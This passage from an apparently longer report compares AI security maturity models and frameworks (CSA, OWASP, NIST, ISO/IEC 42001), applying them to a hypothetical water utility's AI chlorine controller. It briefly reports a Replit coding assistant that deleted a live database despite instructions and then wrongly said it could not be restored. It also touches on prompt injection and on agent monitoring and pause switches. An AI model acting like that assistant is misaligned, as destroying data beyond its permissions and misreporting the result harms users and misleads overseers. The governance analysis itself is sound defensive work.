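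The model divides AI security into twelve categories, which CSA groups into three domains.

| Domain | Category | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance | Policies, approval of AI uses, a register of approved systems |
| Foundational | Organization management | Technical enforcement of those decisions, discovery of unlisted AI |
| Foundational | Identity and access | Logins and permissions for people and AI agents |
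| Foundational | Security monitoring | Logs of prompts, outputs and agents' actions, and alerts based on them |
| Structural | Infrastructure security and resilience | The computers and networks that run AI |
| Structural | Model security | A model's selection, version, origin, permitted settings and behaviour |
| Structural | Application security | Checks on inputs and outputs, limits on tools, human approval |
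| Structural | Data security | Training data and the documents a model may retrieve |
| Procedural | Risk and provider assessment | Review of AI suppliers, models and projects |
| Procedural | AI-supported development and supply chain | Coding assistants and AI components in software |
| Procedural | Privacy, compliance and audit | Legal duties and audit records |
| Procedural | Incident response | Plans for attacks on AI systems and misuse of them |

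CSA advises most organisations to start with the foundational categories, warning that the rest of the model is mostly aspiration if governance and identity aren't working. The SANS governance cap is based on similar reasoning, but CSA only offers advice and does not lower an organisation's level.

Each category has five levels (Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient), which CSA based on those in the SEI's software model. Level 1 has no objectives, because an organisation at that level has no AI-specific practices to measure. Each category has one to three objectives at each level from Level 2 upwards, for a total of between 48 and 144. That is more than the 15 questions in the SANS questionnaire but fewer than the 356 practices in C2M2.

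CSA can use so few objectives because they are indicators. It chose each one because organisations at a given level tend to meet it and those a level below tend not to. One Level 2 indicator is comparing three separate lists by hand to see whether they agree. This is not recommended as a permanent arrangement, but it shows that an organisation has a repeatable process and has not yet established a standard one. CSA claims only that meeting an indicator suggests an organisation is probably at or near that level.

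The approach saves time, but it works best when the organisation has not prepared for the test. A utility that reads the indicators first and carries out only those will look more mature than it is. CSA offers some protection in a companion document that explains, in one sentence per indicator, why each is a sign of wider maturity. If that reason no longer applies because staff prepared the three lists solely for the assessment, an honest assessor can disregard the result.

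The companion document also describes the evidence an assessor would examine for each indicator, including logs, configurations, training records and register entries. This is stronger evidence that staff carry out a practice than the policy that SANS would accept. CSA marks whether each indicator can be checked manually, automatically or either way, so an organisation can use software to gather some of the evidence continuously.

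Every indicator also has a label for the kinds of AI deployment it applies to. There are three:

- Self-hosted, where the organisation runs the model on its own infrastructure.
- Platform as a service (PaaS), where it reaches a model through a cloud company's managed service.
- API/SaaS, where it connects directly to a model provider or uses an AI feature inside online software.

An organisation can skip the indicators for types it does not use. If the example utility's office assistant is part of an online office package, it falls under the API/SaaS type, and the utility does not have to answer questions about running its own servers for it.

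### Why most organisations should not aim for Level 5

CSA suggests a first assessment of about half an hour, in which an organisation compares itself with the general description of each level. The organisation then sets a target and a deadline for each category, checks the detailed indicators and plans the work. A yearly reassessment is reasonable, with quarterly checks on the most urgent gaps in larger or riskier organisations.

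Targets should usually be set below Level 5, at which a programme is fully automated and improves itself. According to CSA, reaching Level 5 is expensive, the step from Level 4 is often steep, and in many cases it reduces risk too little to justify the expense. Many enterprises could reasonably aim for Level 3 or 4 in the foundational and structural categories, and go higher only where their use of AI calls for it. Small organisations, or those new to AI, may start with Levels 2 and 3.

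A water utility has another reason to follow this advice. A system that automatically discovers every chatbot on the office network comes out of the same budget as a second chlorine sensor, which might prevent more harm. Full automation can also be the wrong goal at a treatment works, given what SANS found about false alarms. A utility like the one in the example could reasonably aim for Level 3 in most categories and Level 4 in monitoring and incident response.

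The indicators were new when CSA released the model. Mogull (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, reported that the structure had drawn more than 600 comments and suggestions in public review, but that the indicators had not yet been through one. CSA wanted to release them first and revise them later. It took the structure from a cloud security maturity model that hundreds of organisations have used. IANS's *Intro to the Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0* (2025) describes the same arrangement of twelve categories, three domains and five levels. That use is good evidence that security managers find the categories convenient, but much weaker evidence that a particular AI indicator separates Level 3 from Level 4.

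### The catalogue for individual systems

For the security of a particular AI system, CSA directs organisations to its control catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. The first version, released in July 2025, had 243 control objectives. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) lists 247 in the current version, across 18 domains. Thirteen of the objectives form a domain on model security, covering subjects such as tampering with a model, theft of its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read.

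CSA's maturity model lists the relevant controls from the CSA catalogue beside each indicator that overlaps with them. A utility that wants to reach Level 4 in model security can use these references to look up which safeguards it would need. Some indicators, such as the manual comparison of lists, have no matching control because the catalogue includes only good practice and these indicators describe partial measures.

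AI systems often involve several companies, and the catalogue divides responsibility among five roles: the model provider, the cloud company, the application provider, the provider of the software that links models and tools, and the customer. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), an organisation is meant to identify its AI systems, select the controls for its role, put them in place and check them with a 320-question questionnaire. It can answer the questionnaire itself or send it to a supplier.

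Sending the questionnaire to suppliers may be the more valuable use for an operator. The example utility cannot inspect how a vendor protects the weights of the dosing model, but it can make a completed questionnaire a condition of the contract. CSA also runs an assurance scheme called STAR for AI, with a public registry. A supplier at Level 1 has submitted a self-assessment, while one at Level 2 has passed a third-party audit. These levels depend on who did the assessment and are unrelated to the five maturity levels.

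Bregkou compared the catalogue with several other frameworks, control by control. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, fully covers 145 of the 247 controls and partly covers another 97. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, together with its supplement on generative AI, fully covers only 18 and has no equivalent for 110. Bregkou attributes most of that gap to a difference in purpose, since NIST leaves matters such as data-centre security to other documents. A utility that has worked through NIST's framework can still expect to find many technical safeguards in the catalogue it has not yet considered.

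### What a single stage and a profile each conceal

A board can understand "Stage 2" in a few seconds, and the SANS caps prevent a utility from getting a high score on its strengths alone. But a utility that scores 5, 4 and 1 gets the same overall stage as one that scores 2 on everything, although the first needs a policy and an accountable owner while the second needs improvement almost everywhere. The 3.30 is also less precise than it appears, because it averages numbers that only rank the answers. The questionnaire shows the pillar scores next to the overall stage, and a manager should read the pillar scores first.

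The caps also do not account for a weakness within a pillar. Suppose the utility scores 4 on four of the Govern questions and 0 on incident response, because nobody has decided who takes charge when an AI system causes harm. On a plain average, its Govern score is 3.2. If its other pillars have similar scores, neither cap applies and the utility is at Stage 3. In C2M2, missing even one basic incident response practice would put that domain at MIL0.

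In a CSA profile, incident response has its own level, so the same gap would be immediately visible, but nothing compels anyone to act on it. The utility could report eleven categories at Level 3 and one at Level 1 and still describe itself as a Level 3 organisation, because CSA gives no formula for an overall level. Some Level 4 practices depend on Level 3 in another category, but CSA treats these dependencies as guidance.

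CSA also lets organisations replace an indicator with one that suits them better, as long as it represents the same level. This helps a utility whose equipment is very different from a cloud company's, but two utilities at Level 3 may then have met different tests. A single level for the whole programme can also hide large differences within it. A water utility's IT staff might record every prompt sent to the office assistant while the treatment works keeps no record of the doses its AI sets. A Level 3 rating for monitoring would then be accurate only for the office. CSA expects parts of an organisation to be at different levels, so the utility would do better to assess the office and the treatment works separately, much as the Department of Energy recommends for C2M2.

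The CSA profile is better for planning because each level leads to a short list of actions to take and evidence to collect. The SANS questionnaire is quicker, and a low capped stage may help a security manager persuade a board that an AI policy is urgent. A utility could use the SANS questionnaire for a first assessment and the CSA profile for the plan that follows.

A utility should choose its targets before asking either organisation for help, because both offer services to users who find a gap. The SANS results page invites users to talk to an adviser who can map out training. CSA built an enterprise membership programme around its model. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *From Cloud to AI*, members start with an assessment, receive monthly guidance based on their maturity level and get an annual progress report. WaterISAC introduced SANS to its readers as "A WaterISAC Champion!",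 so the two already had a relationship when WaterISAC made its recommendation. A utility that lets an adviser set its target may end up with a higher one than it needs, though none of this makes the models wrong.

### Where an AI controller fits

Cochran lists the joint guidance for AI in OT among the sources for the SANS model. In that guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of process models that drift and of AI that bypasses safety processes. The 15 questions that determine the score cover neither danger. The word "drift" appears once, in reference to keeping the inventory up to date, and no question mentions industrial equipment. The example utility could therefore reach a high stage without checking whether its dosing model still matches conditions in the river.

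A more practical problem is that Cochran divides incidents into only two kinds. The security team handles security incidents, such as prompt injection or model theft. The legal or risk department handles safety and reliability incidents, such as harmful bias, hallucination (false statements that a language model presents as fact) and legal liability. If a fouled sensor leads use C to overdose the water, there is no attacker, so the incident would go to the legal or risk department. But the person who needs to act is the operator on shift, who may have minutes to return to the old loop. A utility that adopts the SANS model should add a third kind of incident for physical processes and make plant operations responsible for it.

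CSA also describes its categories in terms of office and cloud computing. The infrastructure category, for instance, covers the cloud or data-centre environment in which AI runs. The governance category is a better starting point for the utility because it includes an ethics and safety review for high-risk uses of AI. The utility could put use C through that review, provided the panel included someone who understands chlorine dosing.

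CSA's three deployment types fit an industrial controller badly. Use C is self-hosted by location, since it runs on a computer at the treatment works. But an organisation that hosts its own model can normally choose the model, keep it at a fixed version and inspect its files, whereas the utility may own only a sealed unit whose model the vendor built and retrains. Use C would then resemble CSA's third type, an AI feature inside online software, in that the vendor controls the model, but Use C must keep working when the internet connection fails.

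"Self-hosted" is the safest of the three labels. Choosing API/SaaS could filter out indicators about the computer and network that run the model, both of which are the utility's responsibility at the treatment works. With the self-hosted label, the utility will also see indicators that only the vendor can meet, such as proof of where the model came from. It can turn those into contract terms and should mark them as unmet until the vendor supplies the evidence.

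CSA's control catalogue has a similar limit. CSA's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) described the catalogue's original version as a framework for cloud-based AI systems. The current customer guidelines, CSA's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), define the customer's responsibility in terms of risks from language models and generative AI. Use A fits that definition exactly. Use C reads sensors and outputs a dose, so it probably involves neither, and some controls will apply to it only by analogy. Protection against prompt injection, for example, would become protection against false sensor readings.

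An extension now in preparation could help with AI that acts without approval. *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) proposes tests of whether anyone can bypass human approval, whether limits on a system's actions hold, and whether emergency stops and rollback work under pressure. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit linked to CSA, began the work in June 2026. Pilot audits should follow in 2027, and the annex gives December 2027 as the target for completion.

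The annex concerns catastrophic harm from highly capable AI, and the planned pilots involve AI laboratories, enterprises and cloud providers. A chlorine controller is a much simpler system, but the utility still needs a test of rollback under difficult conditions for use C, well before the end of 2027. It can write a simple version now. On a day of heavy rain, with engineers watching, the utility would switch the AI off and measure how long the old loop takes to bring chlorine back to its set point.

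### Use C under each model

With the SANS questionnaire open, the utility's security manager could apply at least five of the questions to the dosing model.

| SANS question | What the manager would need to find out about use C |
|---|---|
| Inventory and ownership | Is the dosing model on the list, and who is responsible for it? |
| Origin of models | Can the utility verify that an update came from the vendor and that nobody altered it? |
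| Identity and permissions of agents | Can the controller change only the chlorine dose, under its own login? |
| Testing against attackers | Has anyone fed it false readings in a test environment? |
| Incident response and audit trail | Can staff trace a dose back to a decision that a person authorised? |

The question about the audit trail needs some interpretation for use C, because SANS expects a record that leads from a person's authorisation to an agent's action, and nobody authorises the individual doses. The utility would have to trace each dose to a standing approval, such as the signed limits within which that version of the model may operate, and log the sensor readings that led to the dose.

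The Principle of Least Agency, also in Cochran's eBook, applies to use C better than anything in the questionnaire. Under this principle, an organisation must confirm that an agent needs autonomy before deciding what access to give it. The utility would therefore compare the AI's performance with that of the old PLC loop. If the AI saves a little chlorine on calm days and does no better during floods, the utility could keep it as an adviser and let the PLC set the dose.

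In the CSA model, the utility would begin with model security, which includes fixing a model's version, monitoring its behaviour and limiting its parameters. For a language model, these parameters are typically settings that affect how it generates text, but at the treatment works the limits that matter are the highest and lowest dose and how much the dose may change in five minutes. Application security includes enforcing human approval, which the utility could require only for unusual doses.

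Since CSA allows substitutes, the utility could write its own indicators for use C. At Level 2, an operator might check the previous month's doses by hand against written limits. At Level 3, the PLC would enforce the limits, and the dosing model could not change them. At Level 4, the utility would also track how often the PLC overrode the model, and return to the old loop when that happened too often. The evidence would be the PLC's configuration, the record of overridden doses and a dated test of the switch back to the old loop. A neighbouring utility could report the same level in model security after only locking its chatbot to one version.

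## The OWASP models for AI systems and AI agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community that writes free guidance on software security, has produced two maturity models for AI. The AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), which Cycode dates to August 2025, covers how an organisation buys, builds, tests and runs AI systems. The Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, released in June 2026, covers AI agents. An organisation using it grades each agent separately and checks whether its governance is strong enough for that agent. Grading agents separately suits a water utility that has both a fairly harmless office assistant and a potentially dangerous chlorine controller, but OWASP's ranking method can put the controller near the bottom.

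### Eight domains borrowed from software

AIMA adapts OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which software teams use to assess how securely they work. In *AI Inside*, project leader Meucci (2025) presents AIMA as an aid to decisions about acquiring AI as well as developing it, so it is also meant for a utility that buys its AI from vendors. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* lists the subjects of AIMA's eight domains, and the example utility can draw a question from each.

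| Domain | Main subjects | A question for the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Ethics and social impact, transparency, fairness | Does use A answer customers with poor English as well as it answers others? |
| Governance | Strategy, policy and compliance, training | Who may approve another AI controller? |
| Data management | Data quality, accountability, training data | Do the readings behind use B include the new pumps? |
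| Privacy | Minimal data, privacy by design, users' control | How long does use A keep customers' letters? |
| Design | Threats, security requirements, architecture | Which sensor readings could an intruder falsify? |
| Implementation | Secure building and deployment, defects | How does a corrected dosing model reach the plant? |
| Verification | Security tests, tests against requirements, architecture review | Has anyone tried use C on data from a flood? |
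| Operations | Incidents, events, daily management | Who takes over when use C misbehaves? |

AIMA has a domain for fairness and transparency, which C2M2 and the two AI security models lack. That domain and the privacy domain matter little for use C, because river readings are not personal data. None of AIMA's eight domains is about functional safety. The closest fit is testing against requirements, under Verification, which helps only if someone has written the right requirement, such as a limit on how much the dose may change in five minutes.

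Each domain has three levels, from ad hoc awareness at Level 1 to fully integrated and continuously optimised processes at Level 3, according to Tripwire. An organisation with no appreciable activity is at Level 0. Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA* also describes two streams of criteria. "Create & Promote" covers establishing a practice, and "Measure & Improve" covers monitoring and refining it. For incidents at the treatment works, writing a plan for a chlorine overdose belongs to the first stream, while timing each return to the old control loop, and then making it faster, belongs to the second. The division will show when a utility writes many procedures but measures nothing.

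### How answers become a score

An organisation can choose a light or a detailed assessment. In the light one, an assessor works through yes-or-no questions for each practice, relying on interviews and documents without much checking. In the detailed one, the assessor also verifies the answers by looking for proof, such as training records or model evaluation reports, and collects figures on the success metrics that AIMA sets for each practice.

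For SAMM, the parent model, OWASP's *Step 2* recommends the detailed assessment only to organisations that need absolute certainty about their scores. The utility has good reason to want that certainty for the dosing model but does not need it for its office assistant. The light method also has a weakness. OWASP's *SAMM Assessment Guide* warns that SAMM's 90 questions leave some room for interpretation, so teams in the same organisation may answer them inconsistently.

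SecurityCareers.help and Meucci differ on how AIMA turns answers into a score. In SecurityCareers.help's version, an organisation reaches a level only if it answers yes to every question up to and including that level. If it also meets some of the criteria for the next level, it gets a plus, as in "Level 1+". In Meucci's version, each answer scores 0 for no maturity, 0.33 for initial, 0.66 for partial or 1 for full. SAMM averages a practice's two streams at each level, then adds the results for the three levels. If AIMA does the same, a practice can score at most 3.

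Suppose the utility assesses how it handles AI incidents, using questions invented for this example, one per stream at each level. It has a written plan and records every incident, which completes Level 1. At Level 2, operators rehearse the plan, but nobody times them. At Level 3, the return to the old loop is partly automatic, but nobody reviews how well it works.

| Level | Create & Promote | Measure & Improve | Average |
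|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Total | | | 1.83 |

Under the strict rule, the utility is at Level 1+. A manager who rounded 1.83 up to 2 would claim a level the utility has not reached, because nobody knows how long its operators take to restore the old loop. The gap would be much wider for a utility that answered "partial" to all six questions. It would score 1.98 by addition but be at Level 0 under the strict rule if a partial answer counts as a no. An AIMA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

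AIMA may be more useful to the utility as a requirement for suppliers. The vendor of the dosing model does most of the work described in the Design, Implementation and Verification domains, and the utility can ask for its AIMA results in those domains. In his slides, Meucci rates an outsourcer's own internal assessment report as "bad" and a certificate from an AIMA assessment as "good". The "good" rating is too generous if the certificate rests on a light self-assessment by the vendor, so the utility should ask for a detailed assessment and test results. OWASP's AI Testing Guide, which Meucci also leads, describes tests of training data, resistance to attack and performance over time, and their results would give an assessor evidence to examine.

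A utility that wants to assess itself will need to involve several departments, since no single team covers ethics, data, law and engineering. Tripwire adds that tools for testing bias and explaining models are often limited or fragmented, so an assessment can remain theoretical.

### Six kinds of agent

The Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, part of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, is a grid with the kind of agent on one axis and how well the organisation governs it on the other. Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security, who co-led the report, introduced the model at a summit on 4 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) quotes Fogel as saying that most organisations "are deploying agents faster than they can govern them".

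| Tier | Kind of agent | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI, which staff adopt without approval | A clerk's private chatbot account |
| AT1 | An assistant inside a vendor's product, which the vendor fully controls | Use A, as it comes with the office software |
| AT2 | An AI platform that works with the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code | Use A, once it can read customer records |
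| AT3 | An agent that staff set up without programming, and that acts on real data | A billing officer's agent that corrects accounts |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code | An engineer's coding assistant |
| AT5 | A custom agent that the organisation built and controls | An in-house agent that schedules repair crews |

Use B has no tier because it only makes predictions and takes no action. AT0 is the lowest tier but not necessarily the safest, since it covers unapproved tools, which could be capable of almost anything. These tools are also hard to find. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) repeats an IBM figure from OWASP's report that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting shadow AI.

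The governance axis starts at Level 0, where an organisation does not recognise that agents pose distinct risks, keeps few logs and handles any incident as an ordinary IT fault. At Level 1 it runs pilots under a general AI policy, without defining what an agent may do on its own or when it must hand a decision to a person. At Level 2 it has formal policies, a named owner, logs and human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitors agents only periodically. At Level 3 it treats its agents as critical infrastructure. It sorts their work by risk, watches for drift and anomalies in real time, has switches that pause an agent's autonomy, and enforces its policies through software.

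This list of tiers is probably incomplete. Infosecurity Magazine lists the same six tiers and four levels, and Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* describes the same range. But Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the tier axis continues to multi-agent and federated systems, which none of the six tiers covers. An operator with several agents working together should look up its tier in OWASP's report. The six tiers are enough for the single systems at the example utility.

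### Better controls or less autonomy

Each cell of the grid is green, yellow or red. Green means that governance matches the deployment. Yellow means that the security and governance teams may not have full oversight of the agent. Red means that the organisation has deployed an agent without the governance it requires, and Fogel told the summit that organisations should not operate in these cells.

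An organisation can leave a red cell either by investing in controls designed for agents or by reducing the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are adequate. Fogel argues that stronger versions of ordinary security measures are not enough, because agents act at machine speed and monitoring has to keep up. Controls designed for agents include a live record of how an agent normally behaves, a way to contain or stop it immediately, and short-lived credentials.

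Suppose the billing officer's agent at AT3 has only Level 1 governance, and that this puts it in a red cell. The utility could spend perhaps months buying monitoring software and training someone to use it, or perhaps an afternoon changing the agent's permissions so that it drafts corrections for a clerk to approve. For a small operator, reducing the agent's autonomy is usually the better first step, and the utility can restore the permissions later if the controls prove worth buying.

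John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's work on agent security, suggests first finding the most advanced agents in use, then deciding for each workload, starting with the riskiest, whether to invest or constrain. He also acknowledges that OWASP's frequent, lengthy guidance puts a "cognitive tax" on busy teams. A grid that leads to one of two decisions is easier to use than another list of controls.

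### One grade for each workload

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* covers a whole security programme, and the SANS score also describes the organisation as a whole. A utility that applies one target to all its systems will either set it high enough for the treatment works and pay for real-time monitoring of an assistant that drafts letters, or set it to suit the office and give chlorine dosing too little protection.

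Grading each workload avoids this. The utility could accept Level 1 or 2 for use A and spend the savings on reaching Level 3 at the treatment works. Unlike a user of the SANS model, it also has no reason to adopt AI just to improve its grade, because a plant without agents has nothing to govern.

Some governance still has to cover the whole organisation. The same policy and incident team may serve every agent, and the utility can't place an agent on the grid until it knows the agent exists. Grading systems separately can also miss risks that arise when they interact. CyberMaterial's *OWASP Launches Agentic Research Council* (2026) describes a preprint arguing that it is no longer adequate to analyse agents in isolation, because several agents together can create openings for attack that nobody could see at the design stage.

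The same can happen without an attacker. Suppose use B predicts that a pump will fail, a new scheduling agent takes the pump out of service, and the flow through the plant drops just as use C is adjusting the dose for a higher flow. Each system might have looked well governed on its own. When one system's output triggers another's action, the utility should grade the whole chain as one workload, at the level its most dangerous part requires.

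### The chlorine controller on the deployment axis

Use C may not count as an agent in OWASP's sense. OWASP's threat guide *Agentic AI* (2025) defines an agent as software that perceives its environment, reasons about it, makes decisions and acts autonomously to achieve an objective. A dosing model fits that definition if choosing a dose counts as reasoning. But the guide focuses on agents based on large language models, which generally accept instructions in ordinary language, plan their own steps and call on other software, whereas Use C turns four sensor readings into a dose.

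If the utility includes use C anyway, its tier depends on who built the model. A sealed unit whose model the vendor controls and retrains belongs at AT1, but the same model would be at AT5 if the utility's own engineers had written it.

| System | Tier | Likely harm if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant in purchased software | AT1 | A misleading letter |
| Chlorine controller from a vendor | AT1 | Unsafe water for a city |
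| Identical controller, built in-house | AT5 | Unsafe water for a city |
| In-house agent that sorts maintenance requests | AT5 | A late repair |

The deployment axis ranks agents by who controls them and what they can run, not by the physical harm they could cause. This makes sense for the incidents OWASP has studied. Help Net Security reports that 28 of the 53 agent projects in OWASP's survey are coding agents, and that these account for most of the new attack data. An attacker who misleads a coding agent may be able to do anything its user can do on that computer. A dosing controller cannot write new programs, but it can make people ill by changing the dose, which is the only thing it has permission to do.

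Help Net Security's account of the report describes a rule of thumb with the same blind spot, the researcher Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak private data to an attacker. Use C has no access to private data, so it can never meet all three conditions, however dangerous its doses become.

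The governance axis takes some account of harm, since Level 2 requires human approval for high-impact decisions and Level 3 sorts work by risk. But the utility must recognise for itself that setting a chlorine dose is a high-impact decision, and an AT1 label gives it little reason to do so. None of the six tiers mentions industrial equipment, although CyberMaterial reported before the release that OWASP's scheme would extend from lightweight copilots to "complex manufacturing systems".

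A remedy can also reduce risk without changing the rating. If the utility turned use C into advisory AI, with an operator setting every dose, the plant would be much less exposed to the model's mistakes. But the vendor would still control the model, so its tier would stay at AT1 and the cell would keep its colour.

The utility can correct for this by adding a rule that any AI that changes a physical process without approval counts as AT5, whoever built it, and needs Level 3 governance. Nuclear regulators and functional safety standards already grade control systems by the consequences of failure, and the rule would add a simple version of that approach to OWASP's grid. The utility would also get credit for making use C advisory, because the rule would then no longer apply to that use.

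Level 3 suits use C better than Level 2 does. Operators could not give every dose proper thought. Sotiropoulos argues that fast-acting agents instead need a person "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Real-time tracking of drift would help operators notice when the model no longer matches the river. The switch that pauses an agent's autonomy needs more care at a treatment works than in an office, because it must start the old PLC loop at the same time.

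OWASP also handles incidents better than the SANS model, which separates security incidents from safety ones. OWASP wants safety and security teams to respond together when AI acts autonomously on live data. Help Net Security gives the example of a coding assistant at the software company Replit that deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it. No attacker was involved, but one could have used the same permissions to do the same damage. The utility would still need to add its plant operators to the joint team.

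Neither axis records who checked the organisation's claims. Saleme points out that a company relying on its own staff's word can occupy the same Level 3 cell as one that has passed an independent test. Saleme proposes a third axis for the type of evidence, from reading documentation up to repeatedly attacking the running system, and would limit how strong a claim each type can support. For use C, the vendor's manual can support the claim that a pause switch exists. To claim that the switch keeps the water safe, the utility would need a dated record of the chlorine level before, during and after somebody used it.

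## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

AI maturity models and control catalogues most often map to two older documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Montana's law on AI-controlled critical infrastructure cites both. Neither has maturity levels. An operator using the NIST framework compares its practices with a list of outcomes and decides for itself which gaps matter. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor decides whether how the operator manages AI meets the standard, and the operator either gets a certificate or does not.

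### Seventy-two outcomes

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and contains 72 outcomes, each a short statement of something an organisation should have achieved. According to NIST's web page for the framework, more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months.

The outcomes fall under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three apply mainly to individual AI systems. The example water utility would therefore work through those three once for its office assistant and again for its dosing model.

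| Function | Outcomes | Main subjects | An outcome applied to use C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Policies, responsibilities, staff, suppliers | The utility has a plan for a failure of the vendor's model |
| Map | 18 | Purpose, context, likely harms | Engineers have written down the river conditions the model does not know |
| Measure | 22 | Tests and monitoring | Tests show that the model fails safely in those conditions |
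| Manage | 13 | Decisions and responses | Operators know who may take the model out of service, and how |

The outcome in the Measure row addresses physical safety more fully than anything in C2M2 or the AI security models. It calls for evidence before deployment that a system is safe, that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can fail safely, "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The system in use C would probably reach those limits during a flood. To meet this outcome, a utility would have to do much of the testing that the other frameworks leave out.

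NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. A utility that accepts one brief chlorine overdose a year could meet the outcome with the same dosing model that a stricter neighbour would reject. Drinking-water law limits chlorine levels, but it does not specify how often the model may come close to that limit or how quickly operators must notice.

NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability are the foundation for the rest, since good documentation does not make up for a model that sets the wrong dose. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. This definition covers functional safety, and also an AI office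 assistant that tells a customer to drink the water during a boil-water notice. The utility still has to define the conditions, for example as ranges of river temperature, flow and cloudiness.

The characteristics can conflict. Suppose the vendor offers two versions of the dosing model, a neural network and a less accurate formula that operators can check by hand. NIST leaves that choice to the organisation. If the difference in accuracy is small, the formula is probably better for a treatment works, because operators who may have to take over at night can see how it produced a dose.

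### Current and target profiles

An organisation finds its gaps by comparing a current profile, which describes how it manages AI now, with a target profile, which describes the outcomes it needs. NIST prescribes no template for either. Three lines from the utility's profiles for use C might look like this.

| Outcome | Current profile | Target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Documented knowledge limits | The vendor's manual gives a range of river temperatures | Written limits for temperature, cloudiness and flow |
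| Ability to fail safely | Nobody has tested the return to the old loop in heavy rain | A dated test every wet season |
| Ability to disengage the AI | The night operator must phone a supervisor first | Any operator on shift may do it |

The result is a to-do list with no total score. Counting the gaps would mean little, because one untested fallback can matter more than ten missing documents. Adopting more AI doesn't improve the utility's result, which avoids the problem with the SANS questionnaire's Utilize pillar. The method's weakness is that the utility writes its own target profile and can close any gap by lowering the target. Someone outside the treatment works should approve the profile and any later changes.

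In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) built a maturity model on the NIST framework, adding a flexible questionnaire and guidelines for scoring the answers from 1 to 5. They did so because they found that companies followed the framework's recommendations sporadically and selectively, and they worried that a show of good practice could make harmful AI look legitimate.

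The score depends on three criteria. Coverage is how much of the recommended activity the organisation carries out. Robustness is how regular, systematic and well resourced the work is. Input diversity is how much it draws on people with different roles and interests, inside and outside the organisation. An evaluator can then combine the scores for each of the four NIST functions.

Suppose the utility's operators switch use C off every month and record how the old loop copes, but only in calm weather and without consulting anyone outside the control room. Robustness would be high, coverage partial and input diversity low, so an evaluator might give an overall score of 3. The three separate judgements are more useful than the overall score because each calls for a different fix. The other models mostly lack a criterion for input diversity, which matters for chlorine because the laboratory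 staff who test the water, or a dialysis clinic that has to remove the chlorine from it, may know of a danger that the dosing engineers have never considered. However, combining the scores for a whole function has the same averaging problem as before.

### Four tiers and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST's better-known Cybersecurity Framework does have something like a maturity scale. The current version, 2.0, lists 106 outcomes under six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) and separately describes four tiers of rigour in managing cyber risk.

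| Tier | How the organisation manages cyber risk | How the utility might handle updates to the dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Partial | Case by case | An engineer installs an update when the vendor sends one |
| 2, Risk Informed | With practices that management has approved, but without a policy for the whole organisation | The treatment works checks updates, but the pumping stations do not |
| 3, Repeatable | Under a formal policy that it regularly updates | Every site follows the same written check |
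| 4, Adaptive | By learning from experience and from signs of new threats | The utility revises the check after each failed update or new kind of attack |

In version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework, NIST wrote that the tiers did not represent maturity levels. The tiers resemble maturity levels, but there is no formula for reaching one. Managers read the descriptions and choose the tier that fits. NIST does not expect every organization to aim for Tier 4. It encourages moving up when the risks or legal duties are greater, or when the benefit justifies the cost.

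*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It is a profile in the sense of a published adaptation of a framework to a sector or technology, though NIST also uses the word for an organisation's description of its own practices. The draft goes through the framework's outcomes and adds priorities and considerations for AI in three areas: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for cyber defence) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). At the utility, these areas would include protecting the dosing model's training data, using AI to sort alarms from the plant network, and preparing operators for convincing AI-written emails.

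The draft is organized by outcomes rather than tiers, so a utility would still choose its tier from the general descriptions, but it would have a better list of AI issues to consider first. For instance, if its written procedure for checking software updates did not cover retrained models, it could hardly justify rating itself Repeatable.

This draft suits uses B and C better than guidance centred on language models does. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave AI undefined, and their examples include prediction systems, optimisation systems and AI that balances loads on a power grid. They also note that some vulnerabilities are hard to fix because they are inherent in a model or its training data. If an intruder found a combination of readings that makes use C underdose, the utility might wait weeks for a retrained version. Until then, it would need the PLC to enforce a minimum dose.

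However, the Cyber AI Profile covers only cybersecurity. Like C2M2, it does not cover a fouled sensor when no intruder is involved.

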